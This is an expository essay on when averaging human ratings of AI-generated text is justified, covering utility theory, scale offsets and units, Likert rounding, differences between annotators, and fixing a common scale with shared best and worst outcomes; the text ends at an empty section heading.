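# Averaging human ratings on a common scale, and the best and worst outcomes that fix it

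## What a rating measures and what an average assumes

In human evaluation, people called annotators score what an AI system produces, such as a translation, a summary, a story or a spoken sentence. Researchers usually take a sample of outputs from each system they want to compare, and annotators give each output a number. The researchers then average the numbers for each system and call the system with the highest average the best. They mostly treat automatic measures of quality as stand-ins for human scores. In *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*, Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025) used automatic measures to rank the entries in WMT, a yearly competition for translation systems. They called the result preliminary and said the official ranking would be based on human evaluation, which they described as more reliable.

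Some numbers, such as house numbers, have no meaningful average. An average of scores is meaningful only if a point is worth the same everywhere on the scale and, when several people score, worth the same to each of them. Utility theory, the part of economics and philosophy that represents preferences by numbers, gives exact conditions under which averaging works for a single person. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2022) applied the theory to the scoring of generated text in *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation* and concluded that the usual procedure relies on assumptions that researchers rarely state and annotators often violate.

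### How annotators score outputs

The most common format is a short scale of whole numbers, usually 1 to 5, which researchers call a Likert scale, though strictly that term means a set of several such items. The points are often labelled with words, which researchers convert to numbers afterwards. In *My LLM might Mimic AAE* (2025), for example, Black American annotators gave six assessments of texts by people and by language models, each on a scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". The researchers coded the answers from −2 to +2, averaged them over all samples, and used t-tests to check whether the averages differed by more than chance would explain.

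Direct assessment replaces the five boxes with a continuous scale, usually from 0 to 100, and the annotator scores each output separately. *Remedy* (2025) lists it among the kinds of human score used at WMT from 2022 to 2024, along with a variant in which annotators give a score from 0 to 100 and mark the parts of the text that contain errors.

In a pairwise comparison, an annotator sees two outputs and picks the better one without scoring either. Researchers then infer a score for each system using a statistical model such as Bradley–Terry, in which the difference between two systems' scores determines how often annotators are expected to pick one system's output over the other's.

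Developers of language models use the same kinds of data to train a reward model, a network that gives any answer a single number. The number predicts how annotators would score the answer or, when compared with another answer's number, which of the two they would choose. The developers then adjust the language model so that its answers get high numbers from the reward model.

### Judgement and preference

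A score can be a judgement of fact or an expression of preference, and the case for averaging is different for each. The accuracy of a translation is a matter of fact, so if one bilingual annotator rates it 80 and another rates it 60, either one of them has made a mistake or they use the scale differently. If the same two people are asked which of two stories they like, they may disagree without either being mistaken.

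For judgements, the argument for averaging is the same as for repeated measurements in astronomy and surveying. Each score is the true value plus an error. If the errors are independent and fall above the truth as often as below it, they tend to cancel. The typical error of the average then shrinks with the square root of the number of annotators, so the average of a hundred annotators' scores is about ten times as precise as one annotator's score. Errors that all annotators share do not cancel. If every annotator misses the same mistranslated idiom, the average won't reflect the mistake.

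An average of people's preferences summarizes a population, or is perhaps a compromise among its members. There is no true value for it to approach. Its worth depends on questions that more data cannot settle, such as whose preferences should count and whether ten points from one person should weigh as much as ten from another.

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky point out that instructions to annotators often leave terms such as "text quality" undefined, so one annotator may grade correctness while another reports what she enjoyed. In *Too Good to Be Real?* (2026), a hundred university students answered separate questions about fact and preference. They saw a question from a discussion platform with two replies in random order, one by a language model and one by a real user. They chose which reply looked more like the work of a real user, and also which they would prefer to like or endorse. Only the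 first choice has a correct answer, because a real user did write one of the replies.

How researchers should handle disagreement among annotators also depends on whether it comes from error or taste. HelpSteer2 is a dataset of human scores for chatbot answers. According to *Through the Judge's Eyes* (2025), at least three annotators scored each answer on five dimensions of quality, and more were added when the initial scores were far apart. Adding annotators makes sense if the disagreement is error, but if it is a difference in taste, the extra scores only give a more precise estimate of the middle of a divided group.

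It is sometimes hard to tell whether raters disagree because some judge less accurately or because they want different things. In *Beyond Turing Test* (2024), amateurs and experts compared analyses by GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, with analyses by professional analysts. On the subjective aspects of the texts, the amateurs gave GPT-4 higher scores, while the experts gave higher scores to the human analysts. The experts may be better judges of these aspects, in which case the amateurs' scores mostly add error. Or the two groups may want different things from the texts. Then the average over a mixed panel depends on how many of each group the researchers happened to recruit, and a different mix could change the winner.

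### Systems as lotteries

In the simplest case for preferences, one careful annotator reports exactly how much she likes each text. Does the average of her scores show which system she prefers?

A text-generating system may produce different texts from the same prompt, each with some probability. In utility theory, a probability distribution over outcomes is a lottery, and Ethayarajh and Jurafsky treat a text-generating system as one. The prompt is also random, since some prompts are more frequent than others, so running the system amounts to drawing a prompt and then drawing a text. The overall probability of a text is the sum, over all prompts, of the prompt's probability times the probability of the text given that prompt. These overall probabilities form one simple lottery over everything the system can produce.

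Preferring system X to system Y then means preferring one lottery to another. An investor can state such a preference directly by choosing between two mixes of stocks and bonds, but an annotator can't do the same for systems because nobody can survey all the texts a system might write. She can only score texts one at a time, and researchers average those scores to infer a preference between systems. The average score of a sample estimates the system's expected score, which is the score of each possible text times its probability, summed over all texts.

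Averaging is only one way to judge a system by the texts it produces. An annotator might care mainly about the worst thing a system is likely to write, or about which system produces the better text more often. Counting wins can give a different result from comparing averages. Suppose X produces a text worth 60 to her nine times out of ten and a text worth 0 the tenth time, while everything Y produces is worth 55. She will pick X's output in 90 percent of pairwise comparisons, yet the average is 54 for X and 55 for Y. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky object to pairwise comparison for this reason, since a system may win most of the pairs and still be less preferred if it occasionally fails badly.

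### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern identified when a person's preferences between lotteries do follow an average. Their theorem applies to anyone whose preferences satisfy four axioms:

1. Completeness. Given any two lotteries, she prefers one of them or is indifferent.
2. Transitivity. If she finds X at least as good as Y, and Y at least as good as Z, then she finds X at least as good as Z.
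3. Continuity. If Y lies between X and Z in her ranking, some mixture of X and Z is exactly as good to her as Y.
4. Independence. If the same third lottery Z goes into both X and Y in the same proportion, her preference between the two stays as it was.

Such a person has a utility function u, which gives every outcome a number, and she prefers X to Y exactly when the expected value of u is higher for X.

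Bonanno (2015), a game theory textbook, proves this by constructing the function. The person's best text gets utility 1 and her worst gets 0. By continuity, for any text in between there is a probability p at which she is indifferent between having that text for certain and taking a gamble that yields the best text with probability p and the worst text otherwise. This p is the text's utility. Suppose a system produces a text with utility 3/4 half of the time and the worst text the other half. By independence, she is indifferent to replacing the text with utility 3/4 with the gamble she finds equally good. The system then offers a 3/8 chance of the best text and a 5/8 chance of the worst, and 3/8 is also its expected utility. Any system can be reduced in this way to a gamble between the best and worst texts, and she prefers the system with the greater chance of the best (Bonanno lists this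 preference as a separate axiom).

Annotators could violate any of the axioms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) reports that many philosophers do not think rationality requires completeness, since a person may have no view about how two very different things compare. An annotator without a view will still enter a number, because a rating form has no option for this. The same entry describes how transitivity can fail when someone compares cars in pairs, judging the first pair on speed, the next on safety and the last on beauty, because a different feature stands out each time. The same could happen with texts if one pair differs mostly in accuracy and another mostly in wit.

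### Offset and unit

The choice of 0 and 1 as the ends of the scale is arbitrary. Suppose a person ranks three outcomes and places the middle one three quarters of the way from the worst to the best. Utilities of 0, 3/4 and 1 represent her preferences, but so do 1, 4 and 5, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows. The second set is the first multiplied by 4, plus 1. If u represents a person's preferences, so does a·u + b for any number b and any a greater than 0, and no other function represents them by expected value. The offset, b, determines where zero lies, and the unit, a, determines how large one point is.

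All these functions work because multiplying by a positive number and adding a constant doesn't change which lottery has the higher expected utility. Bonanno also argues that no other functions work. Suppose two functions represent the same person's preferences, and each is rescaled so that the worst outcome gets 0 and the best gets 1. Suppose they still disagree about some text, with the first giving it 0.7 and the second 0.6. Now consider a gamble with a 70 percent chance of the best outcome and a 30 percent chance of the worst. According to the first function, the person should be indifferent between the gamble and the text, but according to the second she should prefer the gamble. Both can't be right, so the rescaled functions must agree everywhere. The values of two outcomes therefore fix all the rest, which is why a shared best and a shared worst outcome matter for averaging.

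Squaring the numbers 0, 0.75 and 1 gives 0, 0.5625 and 1, which keeps the outcomes in the same order but changes how some gambles compare with them by expected value. A 60 percent chance of the best outcome, and otherwise the worst, has an expected value of 0.6 on both scales. The squared numbers therefore rank this gamble above the middle outcome, but the person whose preferences we started from considers it worse.

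Temperature scales work the same way. *Preference*, a textbook chapter on measuring utility, points out that the zero and the size of a degree are both conventions, so 10 and 20 degrees Celsius become 50 and 68 degrees Fahrenheit, and the second is twice the first only in Celsius. But a gap twice as large as another in Celsius is also twice as large in Fahrenheit. So if a single annotator keeps her offset and unit steady, the same system has the higher average whichever offset and unit she chose. In a group, each person may have chosen differently, and those choices can change which system has the higher average.

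All of this assumes that an annotator's rating is a utility in von Neumann and Morgenstern's sense, and there is reason to doubt that. Bonanno remarks that it would make no sense to ask someone what her utility function is. To find it, one asks at what odds she would swap a sure outcome for a gamble between the best and the worst. An annotator who rates a story 75 out of 100 has not considered any gamble. She may mean that the story is three quarters of the way up in her own preferences, that it is better than three quarters of the stories she has read, or only that it is fairly good. When researchers average her scores to find the system she prefers, they assume the first meaning.

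### Why five-point ratings can mislead even for one annotator

A five-point rating adds two difficulties of its own, one about the size of the steps and one about rounding.

Taken strictly, the points on such a scale give only an order, as on Mohs's scale of mineral hardness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* explains that talc has the number 1 and topaz the number 8 because topaz scratches talc, and any other numbers in the same order would serve as well. But changing the numbers can change which of two averages is higher, even when the order stays the same. The encyclopedia's entry on decision theory compares a lottery that gives an even chance of outcomes numbered 2 and 4 with one that gives an even chance of outcomes numbered 0 and 5. The first has the higher average, 3 against 2.5. If the top outcome is numbered 10 instead of 5, the outcomes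 keep their order, but the second lottery has the higher average, 5 against 3.

Averaging five-point ratings therefore assumes that the step from 1 to 2 is as large, for the annotator, as the step from 4 to 5. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky cite a 2019 survey of research on generated text in which 31 of 38 papers with Likert scales treated the steps as equal, and only one gave a reason. They consider the assumption impossible to verify. Annotators may also be unsure how large the steps are. In *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026), people who compared original scientific texts with versions rewritten by a language model said they were less sure of their ratings at the intermediate points of the scale. Standardising the scores by subtracting each annotator's mean and dividing by her spread doesn't make the steps equal, because it changes the offset and unit of the scale but not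 the relative sizes of the steps.

Suppose, though, that the steps are equal. Let the annotator's utilities run from 0 to 5 and let her round each one up to the next whole number, so that anything above 2 and up to 3 becomes a 3. Two systems produce two texts each:

| System | Utilities | Mean utility | Ratings | Mean rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 2.9 and 2.9 | 2.9 | 3 and 3 | 3.0 |
| Y | 2.1 and 3.1 | 2.6 | 3 and 4 | 3.5 |

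She prefers X, but Y is half a point ahead in her ratings because rounding adds 0.9 to each of Y's texts, which are just above a boundary, and only 0.1 to each of X's, which are just below one.

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky state the general condition. Write r for what rounding adds to a text, that is, the rating minus the utility. Let X be the system with the higher mean utility. The ratings then reverse the preference whenever

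mean utility of X − mean utility of Y < mean r of Y − mean r of X.

In the example, the left side is 0.3 and the right side is 0.8. The right side cannot exceed 1 because r lies between 0 and 1. A reversal can therefore happen only between systems whose mean utilities are within a point of each other. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky consider this the common case, since a new system is often a small improvement on the last one.

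How often rounding puts the worse system ahead is less clear. When a system's texts are spread evenly across several steps of the scale, r averages about one half, and if this is true of both systems, the effects of rounding nearly cancel. The risk is serious only when the two systems' texts bunch at different places within the steps. Collecting more ratings does not help then, because the averages settle more firmly on the wrong ranking. Rounding to the nearest whole number instead of rounding up can cause the same problem. Texts worth 2.4 and 2.4 become 2 and 2, while texts worth 1.6 and 2.6 become 2 and 3, so the worse pair gets the higher average rating. A finer scale reduces the problem. On a scale from 0 to 100 in whole numbers, rounding can mislead only about systems that are less than one point apart, at least if annotators use the whole scale and do not keep to multiples of ten.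 Ethayarajh and Jurafsky recommend continuous scales partly for this reason.

### When one output spoils the system

No choice of scale can correct for preferences that violate the independence axiom. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky give an example in which an annotator prefers system X to system Y, and neither ever produces offensive text. A third system, Z, sometimes does. If Z is mixed into both, so that, say, one reply in twenty comes from Z, a company that serves the public may find both mixtures unusable. In that case, the preference for X is replaced by indifference between the two mixtures.

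Expected utility cannot represent her preference here. If X's texts are worth 60 on average and Y's are worth 50, the mixture with X averages 9.5 points more than the mixture with Y, however low she rates an insult. The insults lower both averages by the same amount, so a ranking by average score would still put X's mixture first.

People also violate independence in simpler settings. In a well-known problem devised by the French economist Maurice Allais, a person chooses between 100 million dollars for certain and a gamble with a 10 percent chance of 500 million, an 89 percent chance of 100 million and a 1 percent chance of nothing (the sums are from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Taking the certain 100 million seems reasonable. She also chooses between an 11 percent chance of 100 million and a 10 percent chance of 500 million, and here it seems reasonable to try for the larger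 prize. But the second problem is the first with an 89 percent chance of 100 million replaced by nothing in both options, so no utility function can produce both choices. Bonanno reports that most of the people in Allais's 1952 survey, who were trained in probability, chose in this inconsistent way. He takes the result to suggest that expected utility is a theory of how people should choose, not of how they do. That interpretation does little to help human evaluation, because the average is supposed to reflect the preferences that annotators actually have.

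According to the encyclopedia, several decision theorists reply by describing the outcomes more fully. Ending up with nothing after turning down a sure fortune is worse than simply ending up with nothing, and once the two count as different outcomes, the conflict disappears. The philosopher John Broome saw the danger that this could let any preference pass as rational, so he proposed counting two outcomes as different only if the difference justifies a preference between them. The example of the offensive chatbot easily passes his test, because either mixture gives the company a product that it has to withdraw, and it makes sense to be indifferent between two withdrawn products.

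I think this saves the axiom but not the ratings.

If a single output can make a system unusable, the value of each text depends on what else the system produces, which an annotator who scores one text at a time can't know. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky therefore limit averaging to settings where no single output can do this, for instance because the system has a limited set of users and none of them has very much to lose.

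## Why a shared 0–100 scale does not give a shared unit

If no single output can spoil a system, and every annotator satisfies the axioms and reports her utilities exactly on a continuous scale, then each annotator's average scores show which system she prefers. Researchers usually want to know which system a whole population prefers, so they also average over annotators. That result depends on how large a point is on each annotator's scale, which their preferences don't determine.

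### Expected expected utility

Write E[u(X)] for the expected utility of system X to a person with utility function u. Different people have different utility functions, so let p(u) describe how common each function u is in the population. The expected expected utility of X is then

EEU(X) = ∫ E[u(X)] p(u) du.

The word "expected" appears twice because the formula averages over texts and then over people. For a panel of n annotators who count equally, the integral becomes a sum:

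EEU(X) = (E[u₁(X)] + … + E[uₙ(X)]) / n.

*On the Foundations of Expected Expected Utility* (Boutilier, 2003) studies this quantity for software that makes decisions for a user whose preferences are not fully known. The software assigns a probability, p(u), to each utility function the user might have and picks the option with the highest EEU. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky keep the formula but use p(u) to represent the variety among many people instead of uncertainty about one.

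Boutilier warns that decisions made this way are sensitive to how one writes down the utility function. Multiplying one person's utilities by 10 doesn't change her preferences, but it makes her difference between any two systems count ten times as much in the average. With a large enough multiplier, the group ranks two systems as she does, even if everyone else disagrees, unless she is indifferent between them.

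A scale from 0 to 100 fixes the lowest and highest scores annotators can give, but not which texts deserve them. One annotator may save 100 for a translation she couldn't improve and 0 for gibberish. Another may give decent work 70 and poor work 50 without ever having thought about what would deserve a 0 or a 100.

### The same preferences with a different winner

Three annotators, A, B and C, score systems X and Y from 0 to 100. The table shows each annotator's average score for each system's texts. A only gives scores between 50 and 70, B only gives scores between 52 and 72, and C uses the whole scale.

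Utility theory allows us to stretch A's band to the full scale by multiplying her scores by 5 and subtracting 250. For B, we multiply by 5 and subtract 260. C's scores stay as they are.

| Annotator | X, raw | Y, raw | X, stretched | Y, stretched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 55 | 50 | 25 |
| B | 62 | 57 | 50 | 25 |
| C | 40 | 60 | 40 | 60 |
| Average | 54 | 57.3 | 46.7 | 36.7 |

Y wins on the raw scores and X wins on the stretched ones, although no rater has changed her opinion of either system. In the raw scores, A and B each prefer X by 5 points, but C prefers Y by 20, which outweighs their combined 10. After the stretch, A and B each prefer X by 25 points, and together they outweigh C. The systems tie if we multiply A's and B's scores by 2, and any larger multiplier puts X ahead.

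The example doesn't show whether the raw or the stretched scores are fairer. A and B may be cautious people who fit everything from awful to superb into 20 points, in which case the raw average gives them too little weight. Or they may not care much which text they get while C cares a great deal, in which case stretching gives them too much. Both explanations are consistent with the scores and with every choice the three would make between texts or gambles.

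### When the offset cancels and when it returns

Write aᵢ for the number by which we multiply annotator i's utilities and bᵢ for the number we add. If every annotator scores both systems, the difference between the two averages is

average of X − average of Y = (1/n) Σ aᵢ (E[uᵢ(X)] − E[uᵢ(Y)]).

The offsets cancel when we subtract the average of Y from the average of X, because each bᵢ enters both averages equally. The 250 and 260 points in the example therefore had no effect on who won, and the multiplier of 5 determined the winner.

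Ethayarajh and Jurafsky imagine one annotator who scores between 0 and 10 and another who scores between 90 and 100, and argue that the average would be biased towards the second. But if both annotators score both systems, they have the same influence on the ranking, because each uses a band ten points wide. For example, if the first gives system X 10 and system Y 0, and the second gives X 90 and Y 100, both systems average 50. The illustration would work if the bands had different widths. It would also work if the annotators scored different systems, because the offset between their bands would no longer cancel out.

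To see how much damage an offset can do, take a strict annotator and a lenient one who gives every text 20 points more. They agree that Y is 5 points better than X: the strict annotator scores X's texts 60 and Y's 65, and the lenient one scores them 80 and 85. Each system supplies ten texts, and each text goes to only one annotator. Through an accident of scheduling, the lenient annotator gets eight of X's texts and only two of Y's. The averages are

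X: (8 × 80 + 2 × 60) / 10 = 76

Y: (2 × 85 + 8 × 65) / 10 = 69.

X's average is 7 points higher than Y's, although both annotators prefer Y, because the leniency has added 16 points to X's average and only 4 to Y's. More texts in the same proportions would give the same result. Random assignment evens out the proportions as the number of texts grows, and having every annotator score every system equally often removes the problem.

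For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) asked 1,500 people from 75 countries to talk with language models about subjects of their own choosing. A participant wrote an opening message, received replies from up to four of 21 models, and rated each reply by moving a slider between "Terrible" and "Perfect". The software recorded the slider's position as a number from 1 to 100 without showing participants the number. In such a study, a generous participant raises the averages of only the models she happened to rate. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that slider scores are less comparable between people than rankings are. They chose the slider partly because it records how strongly people prefer one reply to another, and partly because researchers can turn scores into rankings later but can't do the reverse.

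### What an average needs to compare

Social choice theory, which studies how to combine the preferences of several people into one ranking, classifies utilities by what one can compare between people. Berdoz and Wattenhofer (2024), in *Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?*, summarise the classification and the rules that each level of comparability leaves open. They require that a rule

- produce a ranking whatever the scores are,
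- put X above Y if everybody does,
- treat all people alike, and
- rank X against Y by the scores of those two alone.

The following table gives the three levels that matter most for ratings.

| What annotators' scores have in common | Changes that must not affect the ranking | Rules that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | A separate unit and offset for each annotator | None |
| Units | One unit for everyone, a separate offset for each | The sum or average |
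| Units and levels | One unit and one offset for everyone | The sum or average, the lowest score, the highest score |

The first row may look surprising, since a utility function contains more information than a ranking. But if each annotator may have her own unit, we can make any gap between her scores as large or small as we like, so we can only compare annotators by which systems they prefer. A rule can then use how many annotators prefer one system to another, but not how strongly they prefer it. The obvious way to count is a majority vote, but with three systems it can produce a cycle. If one annotator ranks the systems X, Y, Z, another Y, Z, X and a third Z, X, Y, then two out of three prefer X to Y, two out of three prefer Y to Z, and two out of three prefer Z to X. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no other rule does better if it has to meet conditions like those above.

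Comparable units are enough for averaging, even if levels aren't comparable. Judging a system by its least satisfied annotator does require comparable levels. On the raw scores of A, B and C, the lowest score is 40 for X and 55 for Y, so Y wins. If we subtract 20 from both of A's scores, the lowest score is still 40 for X but falls to 35 for Y, so X wins. Y's average stays 3.3 points above X's in both cases.

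A researcher who ranks systems by their average ratings assumes that a point is worth the same to every annotator, but not that a 70 means the same to all of them. Someone who reads an average as a grade makes both assumptions. For example, if a company publishes only translations from systems that average at least 80, a lenient panel will pass systems that a strict panel would fail, even if the two panels rank the systems identically.

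### How differently annotators score

Differences between annotators are often much larger than differences between the systems they score. In *Two Emojis of Difference* (2026), three annotators each scored all the emojis that language models had produced for sentences. Differences between the annotators' overall levels accounted for 22.1 percent of the total variation in the scores, and differences between the systems for 0.7 percent.

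The 22.1 percent is a difference in offset, which cancels because all three annotators scored every system. The paper's formula for the reliability of the system averages has no term for it. A more serious problem is that the winner depended on who was on the panel. Gemma-3-27B won with all three annotators. Without the first annotator, Claude-3-Haiku won, and without the third, Mistral-Large won, with Claude-3-Haiku last. Offsets can't produce such changes in this design, so the annotators must have differed in unit, in taste or through random error. The data don't show which. The systems were also so close together that even three people with the same unit might have disagreed about the winner.

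Professional translators differ a lot too. In *Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026), translators scored English-to-Japanese translations by nine systems and one human from 0 to 100, in steps of five. When they saw one translation at a time, two translators' scores for the same translation differed by 20 points on average, almost as much as the gap of about 22 points between the average scores of the best and worst of the ten. When a translator scored the same translation twice, the two scores differed by about 10 points, so random error probably explains some but not all of the difference between translators.

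The unit may not be stable even within one group. In the same experiment, Zouhar and colleagues also showed the translators two, three or four translations side by side. The gap between the highest and lowest system averages then fell from 22 points to between 16 and 19, and the averages of all ten systems rose. If the systems differed in quality as much as before, each point now represented a larger difference in quality.

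Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, come closer to measuring the unit. They reanalysed ratings from OpenAI's 2020 summarization study, in which 15 trained annotators scored summaries of news articles from 1 to 7 on four qualities. The summaries came from 19 sources, most of them language models. Using a statistical model that estimates both the annotators' habits and the quality of the summaries, they found three annotators who were consistently lenient and three who were mostly severe. One of the severe annotators also kept to the middle of the scale, so her unit was effectively larger, with one point from her standing for a bigger difference in quality than one point from the others.

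The paper concludes that some systems looked good only because lenient annotators had scored them. There are reasons to be careful with this conclusion. Most annotators who scored any summary of an article scored all 19 of its summaries, so plain leniency would have raised all 19 scores alike. The paper also fits the model to each system separately, because the researchers couldn't estimate one model for all systems together, and this makes the corrected scores hard to compare across systems. The paper calls its results a proof of concept.

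Two people may also give different scores because one has noticed more. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) compares two groups of annotators who used nearly the same method, marking errors in translations and then scoring the translations. The WMT competition's annotators spent a median of 34 seconds on each segment and marked 0.65 errors in it on average. The other group, which had to meet stricter requirements, took about two and a half minutes per segment and marked 3.34 errors. If the first group also gave higher scores, that would look like leniency, but no change of offset or unit would recover the errors they had missed.

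### Grades as a common language

The mathematicians Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki are more optimistic about comparing scores. They hold that grades can acquire a common meaning when people use them together for long enough, as teachers do with school marks and professional tasters do with wine scores. On this view, a grade works more like a word than a measurement of private feelings. Two people may see colours differently, but they learned the word "red" from the same examples and call the same things red. Two teachers could likewise agree on which essays deserve a B without anyone comparing how much they enjoy reading them.

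Some evidence supports this. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish point out that testing companies use large pools of trained markers, many of them career markers, and that some research has found no widespread large differences in how severely markers in such pools mark. The people who annotate AI outputs are often crowdworkers or experts hired for a short project, who have had much less time to learn a common language.

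Describing what the scores mean also seems to help. Zouhar and colleagues gave their translators a description for each band of the scale. A score from 65 to 80, for instance, means the translation needs light proofreading, and one from 45 to 60 means it is usable only after substantial revision. In a small trial, again with one translation on the screen at a time, the average gap between two translators was 13.4 points with the new instructions and 15.9 with the standard ones. The descriptions may not account for the whole improvement, because the new version also had a tutorial, clearer guidelines and a colour-coded scale with steps. A gap of 13 points is also still large when many systems are only a few points apart.

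In the summarization data, some annotators were much stricter than others, even though they too had written descriptions of the scores 1, 4 and 7. But the descriptions of overall quality were vague, with 1 for a "terrible" summary and 7 for an "excellent" one. Words like these, or the "Terrible" and "Perfect" at the ends of the slider in the PRISM study, may vary in meaning from person to person as much as the numbers do.

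Even a fully shared vocabulary would mainly make levels comparable. Two annotators who agree about which translations are "acceptable" and which are "good" may still value the step between the two differently. Balinski and Laraki therefore rank by the median, the middle grade when all the grades are sorted, instead of the average. The median depends only on the order of the grades, so it needs comparable levels but not comparable units. On the raw scores of A, B and C, the median is 60 for X and 57 for Y, so X wins, although Y has the higher average. To defend the average by appealing to a common language, one would have to show that the annotators share the distances between grades as well as the grades themselves.

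The usual measures of agreement are not enough to show whether annotators use the scale in the same way. Correlation ignores differences in offset and unit, so an annotator who gives three texts 10, 15 and 20 correlates perfectly with one who gives them 20, 50 and 80. In a better test, many annotators would score the same texts, and score some of them twice, so that researchers could estimate how much of the disagreement is random error. If the annotators use the scale in the same way, their scores should have the same level and spread after allowing for that error. This should also hold for a new batch of much better or worse texts, since annotators who grade on a curve would agree within any one batch.

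Researchers can check a grade directly when it describes something outside the annotator's head. If 70 means "needs light proofreading", they can time editors as they correct the translations. If two annotators use the scale the same way, each one's 70s should take about equally long to correct, and the time saved between a 50 and a 70 should be similar for both. With stories or jokes, there is no editing time to measure, and the annotators' choices can't replace it, because a person makes the same choices whatever unit we use for her utilities.

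## Fixing the scale with a best and a worst outcome that all annotators share

Since choices can't determine the unit, researchers who want to average over people have to fix it some other way. The simplest is to pick two outcomes and give them the same scores on everybody's scale. Similarly, on the Celsius scale, setting the freezing point of water at 0 and its boiling point at 100 determines the number for every other temperature.

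### Extremum equivalence

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky take the corresponding condition for utilities from Boutilier's 2003 paper on expected expected utility. The condition is extremum equivalence, and it has two parts:

1. All annotators agree on which outcome is best and which is worst.
2. All annotators give the best outcome the same score, c_max, and the worst outcome the same score, c_min, where c_max > c_min ≥ 0.

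On the usual scale, c_max is 100 and c_min is 0. The requirement that c_min is not negative does not affect what follows, so a scale from −50 to 50 would work equally well.

Annotators who agree on the best and worst outcomes can still disagree about everything in between. One may give a story 20 and another 90, and an average over a population ought to include that difference in taste.

Two fixed scores are enough to set an annotator's scale. If u is a utility function that represents her preferences, every other such function has the form v = a·u + b, with a greater than 0. Let B be the best outcome and W the worst.

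1. The fixed scores require that a·u(B) + b = c_max and a·u(W) + b = c_min.
2. Subtracting the second equation from the first removes the offset: a·(u(B) − u(W)) = c_max − c_min.
3. She prefers B to W, so u(B) − u(W) is positive and we can divide by it: a = (c_max − c_min) / (u(B) − u(W)). This is the only possible unit.
4. The second equation then gives the only possible offset: b = c_min − a·u(W).

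Only one function is left:

v(x) = c_min + (c_max − c_min) · (u(x) − u(W)) / (u(B) − u(W)).

We get the same result whichever u we start from. If we multiply u by 10 and add 3, the 3 disappears from both differences and the 10 cancels in the fraction. The person who could number her three outcomes either 0, 3/4 and 1 or 1, 4 and 5 must now number them 0, 75 and 100, because (4 − 1) / (5 − 1) is also 3/4. Fixing both extremes leaves only one way to write down each person's utilities, so every system has a definite expected expected utility.

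The formula only stretches and shifts the scores, so researchers can apply it to each annotator's average for a system instead of to every score.

### What a score of 70 means

The fraction in the formula is the probability p from the proof of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem. It is the probability at which the annotator is indifferent between x and a gamble that yields B with probability p and W otherwise. (Setting p·u(B) + (1 − p)·u(W) equal to u(x) and solving for p gives the fraction.) On a scale from 0 to 100, x scores 100·p, so a text scores 70 if the annotator is indifferent between getting it for certain and a gamble with a 70 percent chance of the best text and a 30 percent chance of the worst.

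The question used to find p is the standard gamble. *Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities* (2012), a paper on software that learns what its users want, uses the same construction and calls the best and worst outcomes "anchor outcomes". According to Bonanno, a person has to answer at most m − 1 questions to cover m outcomes. In the first, she ranks the outcomes, and her answer to each of the others gives the probability for one outcome between the best and the worst.

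Few people could name such a probability directly, so *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems* (Boutilier, 2002) breaks the standard gamble into yes-or-no questions. The annotator first says whether she prefers having this text for certain to a gamble with a 50 percent chance of the best text and a 50 percent chance of the worst. If she does, the text's score is above 50, and the next gamble can offer a 75 percent chance of the best text. Each answer halves the range of possible scores, so seven answers narrow it to less than a point if she makes no mistakes.

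An annotator will sometimes answer wrongly, and Boutilier's method allows for this by assuming a fixed error rate. Suppose the software starts by treating a text as equally likely to be worth more or less than 50, and people answer such questions wrongly one time in ten. One "yes", meaning more than 50, raises the probability that the text is worth more than 50 to 90 percent. A second raises it to nearly 99 percent if the mistakes are independent. Boutilier also takes into account the effort of answering, and treats a question as worthwhile only if the answer is expected to improve the final decision by enough to outweigh that effort.

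*Individual utilities of life satisfaction reveal inequality aversion unrelated to political alignment* (2025) treats mistakes differently. The study uses gambles to find how much people value different levels of satisfaction with their lives, and its model makes a person more likely to choose correctly when more is at stake:

P(she takes the gamble) = exp(σ·U_gamble) / (exp(σ·U_gamble) + exp(σ·U_certain)).

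σ measures how closely her choices follow her utilities. If σ is 10 and the gamble's utility is 0.1 higher, she takes it about 73 percent of the time.

The shared best and worst outcomes are still needed to fix the unit of an annotator's utilities, even with data on how consistently she chooses. Doubling all her utilities and halving σ leaves every probability in the formula unchanged, so an annotator who wavers may care little about the outcomes, or she may care a great deal and answer carelessly.

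### Ratings as answers to a lottery question

In practice, an annotator would see the two references, or a description of them, and place each text between them by intuition, because asking her about several gambles for each of a thousand texts would be too much work.

An annotator can score the worst and best references correctly and still give scores in between that don't match the gambles she would accept. Suppose she gives the references 0 and 100 but scores everything in between too low, so that a text for which her probability is p gets 100·p² instead of 100·p. Every text from system X has p = 0.6. Half of system Y's texts have p = 0.1, and the other half are as good as the best reference.

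| System | True scores | True average | Ratings | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 60 and 60 | 60 | 36 and 36 | 36 |
| Y | 10 and 100 | 55 | 1 and 100 | 50.5 |

She prefers X, but Y has the higher average rating. Her ratings of the two references can't reveal the problem, since she scores both correctly. Researchers could find it by asking her the lottery question about a few texts in the middle of the scale and comparing her answers with her ratings.

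The two may also legitimately differ because an annotator dislikes risk. She might feel that a story lies halfway between the references, at 50, and still refuse the gamble until the chance of the best story reaches 70 percent. With money, one can partly separate how much she values an outcome from how she feels about risk. Bonanno calls a person risk averse if she prefers the expected value of a money lottery for certain to the lottery itself. Stories have no expected value until someone has put numbers on them, so von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory gives only one number, 70, which doesn't separate how good the story is from how cautious she is. That is the right number for predicting which of two systems she prefers, since using a system means taking a gamble on what it produces. The 50 may be more useful for measuring how much pleasure the stories give her, but expected utility theory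 gives no reason to average it.

### The three annotators again

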